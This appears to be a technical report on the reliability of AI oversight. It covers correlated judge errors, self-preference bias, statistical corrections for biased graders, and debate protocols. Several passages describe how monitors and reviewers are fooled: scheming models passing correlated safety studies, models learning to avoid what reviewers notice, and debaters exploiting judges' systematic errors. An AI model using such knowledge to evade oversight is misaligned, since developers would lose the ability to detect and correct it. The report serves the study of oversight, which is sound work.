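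Suppose that $n$ overseers judge the same output. Each one's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two overseers' errors have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average error combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

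Independent overseers would give $\sigma^2/n$. A correlated panel is therefore only as precise as an independent panel with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

members. For nine overseers with $\rho = 0.6$, this is $9/5.8$, or about 1.6. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 3 overseers | 9 overseers | 100 overseers | Upper limit |
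|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Dependent sources of any kind, not just overseers of AI, are together equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, as Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

The formula describes only the variance. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the overseers share, even when $\rho$ is zero. Correlation can't be used to detect this bias, because correlation depends only on how each overseer's errors vary around that overseer's own average. For example, overseers who are each 5 points too generous on average can have uncorrelated errors.

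Correlation does capture errors that depend on the output. The judge in the first section who overrated long answers and underrated short ones had a mean squared error of 89, of which 64 came from length. If all the judges had this preference, their errors would have a correlation of $64/89 \approx 0.72$, so no number of them could be worth more than 1.4 independent judges.

### How often models make the same mistakes

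Asking the same model to judge repeatedly adds very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 for repeated samples from the same judge. At those values, even unlimited samples are worth at most 1.5 independent judgments. Their smallest judge's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one sample to 48.2% with a majority vote of five.

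Different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models.

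It seems to continue in newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels choose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set with reference labels:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
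| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

These figures imply that when one of the three models in the second row is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, the rate would be 8%.

The effective number compares a panel only with its own members, so a high one doesn't mean the panel is accurate. The second panel has the lowest effective number in the table and the most accurate vote. The paper's introduction says the mixed panel was the most accurate, but that is true only for the other dataset, of safety-related answers, where the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three leading models scored 68.0%.

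Ignoring the correlation leads to false certainty. When ten judges vote on 100 pairs, a developer might treat the result as 1,000 separate observations. In repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench, that method found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets the best member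 beat the panel, but a developer without ground truth wouldn't know which member was best.

Some of the correlation could come from questions that are hard for everyone. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. The cause of the correlation makes no difference to someone relying on the vote.

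### Are people's errors less correlated?

On Kohli's three datasets, ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. The formula above gives correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 for these annotators, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

The comparison favors people, though. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 annotators and drew the human panels from the same annotators' labels. If most people misread a sentence, their shared mistake counts as the truth, and models that all read it correctly count as sharing an error. The estimate also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for their individual habits.

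People can share errors, as the evaluators of the simulated robot hand did. Kohli's result suggests that human panels are more diverse on this kind of task, but it can't show how they compare in cases where most people are wrong.

### Judges that favor models like themselves

Shared mistakes also affect how judges score other models. Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, which are right on 80 questions out of 100. A weaker model gets 60 right, all among those 80. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the weaker model gives the same wrong answer 12 times, so the judge gives it 72, which is 12 too many. A stronger model gets 95 right, including all 80 that the judge gets right. Three of its five wrong answers match the judge's, so the judge gives it 83, which is 12 too few. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real judges, which overrated models less accurate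 than themselves, particularly models from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues found that each of nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the two models scored 41% and 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. These are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

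It is harder to establish whether judges are biased toward their own answers, since a good model may prefer its answers because they are better. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using criteria that a program could check. On coding tests, most judges were more likely to pass their own failing work than failing work from unrelated models. On medical conversations, where the reference was a vote of five judges, the direction of the bias varied by judge. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers 1.5 times as often as those of unrelated models, while Llama 4 Maverick did so 0.7 times as often.

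Much of the self-preference reported in earlier studies was probably uncertainty. A judge that can't solve a problem may be close to guessing when it compares two answers, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. One small Qwen model favored its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more often than it favored the substitutes. Across the experiments they repeated, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

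A smaller preference remains after careful controls. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges rated the same models, and no judge rated its own answers. Models in all four families tested got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other judges. The preference may come partly from familiarity, because it shrank by 61% once the researchers accounted for how predictable each judge found the text.

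Two newer studies differ on whether judges prefer their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference among ten recent judges after controlling for quality, while in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. Models rated selections they had made in the first study and answers they had written in the second, which may explain the difference. Hiding the models' names had almost no effect in the medical study.

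Adding overseers from other model families helps reduce the effect of each judge's bias toward its own family. If each of five judges gives its own family 8 extra points, the average gives each of those families only 1.6. The five families benefit equally, so the bias doesn't change their ranking relative to each other, but it puts a model from a sixth family at a 1.6-point disadvantage. In practice, judges favor their own families by different amounts, and Pombal and colleagues found that a five-family committee reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

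A second copy of the same model is a poor addition, especially for monitoring. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier turn. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples that the monitors did not produce, so monitors can look more reliable than they are.

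### When every judge is too lenient

Combining judges can partly cancel out differences in their leniency. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of the items it judged, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%, so combining them moderates the strictest and the most lenient. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that groups of judges were less biased than single judges, and that varying the prompts and rating scales as well as the models reduced bias further.

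Voting doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' programs. Most of the models accepted at least 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

Judges whose errors were more independent could have done even worse. If each of 14 judges rejects a bad output 25% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least half of them will reject it only about 4% of the time. By the Condorcet jury theorem, as a group of independent voters grows, its majority becomes almost certainly right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certainly wrong if each is right less than half the time. These judges were right less than half the time on bad outputs, and they did better than 4% only because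 some bad outputs were obvious to many of them at once.

A different voting rule can help somewhat. When four votes were enough to reject feedback, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid items and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

### OpenAI's second grader

Sheahan and Carroll produced OpenAI's ranking of 15 models on public WildChat conversations with their original judge and again with o3. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.971, and only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. This agreement shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on the quirks of one judge, but it proves little else.

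A bias that both OpenAI judges share could still go unnoticed. Suppose an OpenAI model misbehaves in 5% of its replies and a competitor's model in 4%. If both judges miss two fifths of the OpenAI model's misbehavior and none of the competitor's, they will both report rates of 3% and 4%, and so agree that the OpenAI model misbehaves less often when it actually misbehaves more.

A judge from another developer would be a better check, since any preference for its own family would favor different models. If the ranking stayed the same, family preference would be unlikely to explain it. The judges could still share other errors, as the leading models from different companies did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

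### Correlated evidence in AI safety research

Developers face the same problem when they combine studies instead of votes. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis and colleagues consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is safe. They argue that this research could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Human research also contains undetected errors, but they give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch:

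- Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.
- Agents share weights, training methods and data, which makes their errors more correlated.
- Agents can produce far more research, so an assessment may rest on many studies with complex, hidden connections.
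- Making a superhuman system safe may require arguments that people can't follow.

Combining studies can produce an overconfident assessment even if each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To put numbers on this, suppose the model has a 5% initial chance of scheming, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. Every paper states this 10% chance. A harmless model always passes, while a scheming model passes each study half the time if the theory is right and always if it is wrong.

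Taken alone, each study would let a scheming model through 55% of the time. An overseer who treats the ten studies as independent calculates the first of these probabilities that a scheming model passes them all, but the correct one is the second:

$$0.55^{10} \approx 0.0025, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.101 .$$

After ten passes, the overseer puts the chance of scheming at 0.013%, when it should be 0.53%, about 40 times higher. Further studies based on the same theory could never bring the correct figure below 0.52%.

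Measuring the correlation between pairs of studies might not be enough to fix this. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The dependencies can also change suddenly if a new model gains an ability that many studies had assumed it lacked.

Correlation makes an assessment overconfident, but not necessarily too favorable. If ten studies shared an assumption that exaggerated the danger, they would make a model look worse than it is. Assessments become too favorable because of training on approval, the first of the five reasons, and the decision to release models whose assessments look good.

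It's also unclear how much worse AI research would be than human research. Bowkis and colleagues' own example of a shared error comes from human research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous ether, a medium for light waves, without good evidence. The measurements of correlation among models come mostly from short questions with fixed answers, so they don't show how correlated the errors in AI-produced studies would be. And if agents' mistakes are unlike people's, errors should be more independent in a team of both than in a team of only one or the other, provided the members can recognize mistakes they wouldn't make themselves.

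Some errors can be found without relying on a reviewer's judgment. A computer can check a formal proof, and developers can discover many faults in today's models by using them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that such checks work for well-defined tasks and that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. They are concerned about the judgment still needed to decide what the results imply for a more capable model, where the first serious mistake could be catastrophic.

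The large amount of research that AI agents produce could also be an advantage if they tested the same claim in different ways. In the example, ten more studies based on the same theory would leave the chance of scheming at about 0.52%, while ten based on an unrelated theory, also with a 10% chance of being wrong, would reduce it to 0.05%. Choosing such studies requires knowing which assumptions the existing ones share, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some of these assumptions to be unknown.

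## How can a bias in oversight be measured and corrected?

A developer can measure an overseer's bias by checking a sample of its judgments against ground truth, then use the result to correct the reported rates. This correction is simple to calculate and works well for common behaviors. But it corrects only the average, and only if the overseer makes the same errors elsewhere as in the sample. Researchers have also tried to make overseers less trusting, but the overseers then often reject more good work.

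### Where the ground truth comes from

Bias in oversight is easiest to measure on tasks with known answers, such as exam questions or programs with thorough tests, because developers can easily count the overseer's mistakes. But developers need oversight most on tasks without known answers, and the results may not carry over to those.

The same idea can be applied to open-ended work by planting flaws in it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

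The figure of 71 depends as much on how hard the errors were to find as on GPT-5.5's ability. Litvak's first set was too easy to be useful, so he or she made the errors subtler, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the mistakes in real papers. Litvak also couldn't count the false alarms among GPT-5.5's 512 comments, because the original papers had flaws of their own, and some comments that didn't match one of Litvak's errors may have been right.

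Planted errors can test people too. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, replaced some of an AI judge's scores for teaching videos with wrong ones, then showed the scores to 12 experts. The experts knew that the judge could be wrong but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores.

Expert re-review of a random sample is slower, but it measures the errors that overseers make in practice. The sample must include outputs that the overseer approved, because rechecking only the rejected ones can't reveal false approvals. The guide by Fang and colleagues recommends deciding in advance how much agreement with the experts is enough, and keeping the experts' labels out of the judge's prompts and training data. Auditors also shouldn't see the overseer's verdict before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're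 Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the AI judge's verdict, which pulls the labels toward that verdict.

Developers can check their beliefs about an unreleased model by recording forecasts of its behavior and scoring them after release, as OpenAI did with its simulated conversations.

### What FindTheFlaws measured

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five datasets of long answers to hard questions. Experts checked which answers were correct and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded what was wrong. The researchers then tested whether AI models could tell correct answers from flawed ones and identify the flaws.

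| Material | Source of the flaws | Correct or flawed? F1, best model / comparison | Flaw identified, best model / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | A model's own mistakes | 0.94 / 0.55 | 80% / 34% |
| Graduate-level science | Experts wrote them | 0.80 / none | 69% / 79% |
| Mathematics | A model wrote them | 0.87 / none | 87% / 91% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | Model-written arguments | 0.97 / 0.89 | 77% / 60% |
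| Lojban, sentence by sentence | Model-written answers | 0.90 / 0.92 | 87% / 87% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | Model-written answers | 0.94 / 0.94 | 82% / 85% |

The comparison is with human experts, except in science and mathematics, where it is with OpenAI's o3 model given the correct and flawed solutions side by side. For the medical questions, the comparison is with a single clinician, and several clinicians working together might have done better.

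F1 combines the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. An overseer who accepts answers too readily can still get a high F1. One who accepted every answer would score 0.67 on the science questions, where half of the solutions are correct, and 0.81 on the surgery sentences.

The newest models in the study were o3 and Claude Opus 4, so today's models would probably score higher. The gap between recognizing that a solution is flawed and identifying the error may persist even as scores improve. GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at telling flawed science solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. A test that records only approvals and rejections gives full credit to an overseer who rejects bad work for the wrong reason.

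The hardest flaws to find were in arguments that reached the right verdict on a program without correctly identifying its errors. The best model found the problem in 40% of these arguments, versus 26% for the human baseline, although low agreement among the experts suggests some cases were ambiguous. METR criticized Anthropic's risk reports for this kind of flaw, accepting the conclusion but not all of the reasoning.

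### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once an audit has measured how often reviewers catch bad transcripts and clear good ones, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening can correct the rate they report. Let $\pi$ be the true share of bad transcripts, $s_e$ the share of bad ones that reviewers flag (the test's sensitivity, in the medical sense) and $s_p$ the share of good ones that they clear (its specificity). Reviewers then flag a share

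$$p = s_e\,\pi + (1 - s_p)(1 - \pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}.$$

Suppose that reviewers flag 6% of transcripts, and an audit finds that they catch half of the bad ones and clear 99% of the good ones. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.06 + 0.99 - 1}{0.50 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.05}{0.49} \approx 10.2\% .$$

To check this, take 1,000 transcripts of which 102 are bad. Reviewers flag 51 of those and about 9 of the 898 good ones, for a total of 60. The other 51 bad transcripts are among the 940 that reviewers cleared, and the formula can't be used to identify them.

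The raw rate can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The switch occurs at a true rate of $(1-s_p)/(2-s_e-s_p)$, which is about 2% for these reviewers.

Correcting the bias makes the estimate less precise. For $n$ reviewed transcripts and an audit containing $m_1$ bad and $m_0$ good ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

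$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{s_p(1-s_p)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{s_e(1-s_e)}{m_1}}{(s_e+s_p-1)^2}.$$

With 10,000 reviewed transcripts and an audit of 100 bad and 500 good ones, the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of 2.8 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7.4% and 13.0%. The raw estimate of 6% has a margin of only 0.5 points, but it is far from the true rate. Reviewing more transcripts would barely narrow the corrected interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the audit.

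Small errors in estimating reviewers' accuracy have large effects on the corrected rate. In an audit of this size, reviewers who clear 99% of the good transcripts raise five false alarms. If they had raised ten, the corrected rate would be 8.3%. Planted flaws that are too easy to spot also distort the result. If reviewers caught 71% of the planted flaws but only 50% of the natural ones, the formula would give 7.1%, and the developer would wrongly believe that the bias was gone.

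### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, combines many judgments from a readily available judge with a few from experts. It needs only that judge's average error on a random sample, not separate estimates of how often the judge catches bad cases and clears good ones.

Suppose that an AI judge reports misbehavior in 4% of 100,000 cases. Experts audit 1,000 of these at random and find misbehavior in 7%, while the judge finds it in 4.5% of the same 1,000. The judge's reports are therefore 2.5 points too low, and the corrected estimate is

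$$4\% + (7\% - 4.5\%) = 6.5\% .$$

The estimate differs from the experts' 7% because the judge flagged slightly more of the audited cases than of the whole collection, which suggests that the audit sample was, by chance, slightly worse than average.

The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree about individual cases. If $d$ is the expert's verdict minus the judge's (1 for bad and 0 for good), the variance is

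$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{m},$$

where $p$ is now the judge's rate, $n$ the number of cases it judged and $m$ the number that experts audited. Suppose that the judge caught 40 of the 70 bad cases in the audit and raised 5 false alarms. The methods then compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 4.0% | ±0.1 points |
| Experts alone | 7.0% | ±1.6 points |
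| Rogan–Gladen | 6.1% | ±1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.5% | ±1.2 points |

The experts would have to audit about 1,870 cases to get the same margin without the judge.

A worse judge can make the estimate less precise than using the experts alone. If the judge had flagged only 10 of the 70 bad cases and wrongly flagged 35 others, it would still have flagged 4.5%, and the corrected estimate would still be 6.5%. But the margin would be 1.9 points, wider than with the experts alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge less weight the less it agrees with the experts. It would estimate 6.6% with the better judge and 6.9% with the worse one.

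Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. However, Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the audit has a different mix of good and bad cases from the full collection, provided the judge is as accurate on each kind of case in the audit as in the full collection. It is therefore better suited to tests with planted flaws, where the researcher decides how many cases are bad, while prediction-powered inference suits random audits better.

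### Attempts to debias the overseers

Correcting a rate afterward doesn't help an overseer who has to decide about a particular output. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of presenting GPT-4o's advice to 400 people. Participants first answered a hard logic question, then saw the advice, which was wrong half the time, and answered again. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

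| Presentation of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Reasoning without the final answer | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting the model's uncertainty mostly made people more suspicious. Their sensitivity in signal detection terms ($d'$) rose only from 0.26 to 0.36. The increases in rejected good advice were not statistically significant on this task. Withholding the final answer had a clearer drawback on a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar. If any movement toward the advice counts as following it, the share of people who followed helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who resisted unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took for their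 first answer.

The reminder was the only version that improved the balance between following good and bad advice, and only on the logic questions. People may also start to ignore such a reminder if they see it every day.

The highlighting marked words that the model had been unlikely to choose, but a word can be unlikely even when the model is confident in its answer. In the earlier experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged answers more accurately when the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, so having the model say "I am not sure" may be more useful than highlighting words.

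Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment had to answer before seeing any advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier evidence that answering first reduces over-reliance. Even so, the people in the experiment who saw ordinary advice followed it more than half the time when it was wrong. Answering first can also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians little once they had formed a hypothesis. The experts in the study by Dong and colleagues had also rated the videos before seeing the AI's scores. They rarely changed their ratings afterward, revising 17% when the AI's score was right and 21% when it was a planted error.

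Showing evidence without a verdict has worked better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence, they relied too much on the AI. As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that steered them toward an answer became harmful.

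AI-written critiques find real problems but also raise many false alarms. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 computer architecture papers. The AI recovered most of the human reviewers' concerns, including every major one for 17 papers, but also raised many non-issues. It tended to raise more of them on the papers where it recovered more of the human comments. Where the two disagreed about how serious a shared concern was, the AI rated it more serious in 233 cases and less serious in 99. (Some of the apparent false alarms may be real flaws that the human reviewers missed.)

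A critique can also make overseers' errors less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Ratings of one paper are weak evidence, but if a shared critique is misleading, everyone who relies on it may make the same error. Developers have to test whether a critique improves judgments, as with the list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote for Recchia and colleagues' participants.

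### When a correction fails

Both statistical corrections treat the experts' labels as correct. If experts miss three in ten bad cases, they will label only 7% of cases as bad when the true rate is 10%, and a larger audit will only estimate that 7% more precisely. One of the videos in the study by Dong and colleagues placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted not knowing enough to judge it. The AI judge caught the mistake, but an audit based on these experts' first ratings would have counted its correct objection as a false alarm.

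Random audits can also miss rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 cases, a random audit of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of finding no examples. If it finds none, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.3%, which is 30 times the true value. The Rogan–Gladen correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate was estimated from three labeled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. No formula can recover defects from a judge that reports none, as happened in a batch described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

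Prediction-powered inference also needs enough expert labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that with very few labels, the method can do worse than using those labels alone, and sets a minimum of 15. That wouldn't be enough for rare behavior, since 15 random cases would almost certainly contain no examples of it.

Corrections also go out of date when the model changes. Suppose the next model misbehaves as often as the one in the transcript example, in 10.2% of cases, but its misbehavior is harder to spot, so reviewers catch a quarter of it instead of half. They would flag 3.4% of transcripts, and the old correction would give an estimated misbehavior rate of 5.0%. The developer would conclude that misbehavior had halved. This is a realistic risk if training on human approval has taught the new model to avoid whatever reviewers notice.

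Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which using the same correction for two models made the comparison between them less accurate. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but an AI judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of labels for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so no single correction could fit both. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval didn't include the true difference either.

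Fiedler recommends reporting $s_e + s_p - 1$, the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, separately for each model. The value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the biology case, it was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, which was enough reason not to trust the comparison.

### Unequal costs and cautious thresholds

If accepting a bad output is much worse than rejecting a good one, an overseer should reject outputs that are probably fine. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a false approval cost $k$. An overseer who puts the chance that an output is bad at $q$ expects to lose $kq$ by accepting it and $1-q$ by rejecting it, and so should reject it whenever

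$$q > \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

For $k = 19$ the threshold is 5%, so an overseer who is 90% sure that an output is good should still reject it. Bo and colleagues similarly argue that the error to prioritize depends on the stakes, and that over-reliance is especially dangerous in medicine and law.

More caution is worthwhile when bad outputs are more common. The even-handed and suspicious overseers in the first section are equally good at telling good work from bad. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, the suspicious one accepts 15 fewer bad outputs but raises 252 more false alarms, so its caution is worthwhile if a false approval is at least 17 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 are bad, a false approval has to be about 185 times as harmful. Setting the threshold well therefore requires an accurate belief about how common bad outputs are, and the suspicious overseer's rejections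 don't provide one.

Caution doesn't correct a favorable belief either. Suppose an overseer rejects any output it thinks has more than a 5% chance of being bad. If it puts the chance at 2% for an output when it should be 10%, it wrongly accepts that output. Lowering the threshold to 1% would fix this case, but the overseer would also reject outputs whose 2% estimate was right. If the flaw is so well hidden that the overseer's estimate is 0.1%, it would accept the output even with the lower threshold.

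Building caution into the estimate itself causes further trouble when several people handle the estimate. Suppose an evaluator correctly estimates a 2% risk but reports 4% to be safe, and a manager who doesn't know this doubles it again. The developer then rejects the model because 8% is above its 5% threshold, even though the correct estimate was below it and the threshold already allowed for the harm a mistake could do.

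## Can oversight withstand errors that nobody has located?

In theory, oversight can withstand errors that nobody has located if they are rare enough. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has proposed a debate between AI systems in which a false claim should lose even though nobody knows which questions the human judge gets wrong. This requires the judge's error rate to stay below a limit, which nobody can check for the hardest questions. Experiments with simpler debates have found some benefits, but also judges who lean toward whichever side uses the right rhetoric.

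### How debate uses a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person (or a weaker AI) judges which answer is right. The judge may not be able to find the flaw in an answer, but the opposing system has an incentive to find it and point it out. The method relies on lies being easier to refute than to defend.

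Debate also saves labor. Suppose a question about a model's safety splits into ten smaller questions, each of those splits into ten more, and so on for six levels. People could in principle answer the million questions at the bottom and combine the results. In a debate, one system answers the ten questions at the top, its opponent picks an answer to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach an answer a person can judge directly. If the answer to the original question is false, at least one of the answers supporting it must also be false, so a good opponent can follow the false answers down to one that the person can reject.

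This breaks down if the person gets that last question wrong. Irving notes that systematic human bias can make even the full set of a million answers unsafe to rely on, before anyone trains a debater. One of Irving's examples is automated safety research, which many organizations plan to supervise with such methods. People love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, and a judge with that bias would err in favor of the research that is supposed to keep models safe.

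*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might use debate to argue that a model is safe. One step is to infer from a model's skill at debating that it is mostly honest. This inference can fail if human judges make systematic errors, since a model could also win by exploiting them. Irving's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025) tries to repair this step.

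### Letting one debater overwrite the judge's answers

Irving treats the human judge as a random function,

$$H : X \to \Delta Y ,$$

which takes a question from the set $X$ and returns a probability distribution over the possible answers $Y$. Collecting more answers averages out the randomness but doesn't help on questions that most people get wrong.

Irving then assumes that $H$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$. Nobody has to know which questions these are. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over a statement. Alice tries to convince the judge that it is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob also gets a classifier $R$, which marks some questions with a 1. Whenever the debate asks the human a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with anything at all. The only restriction is

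$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\,[R(x) = 1] \le \varepsilon .$$

Suppose Alice's statement is false and the underlying debate would reach the right verdict if people never erred. Bob can mark the questions that people get wrong and replace each wrong answer with the right one. The debate then runs as if people never erred, and Alice loses. So the rule removes false approvals, as long as the errors fit within Bob's allowance and Bob is capable enough to find them.

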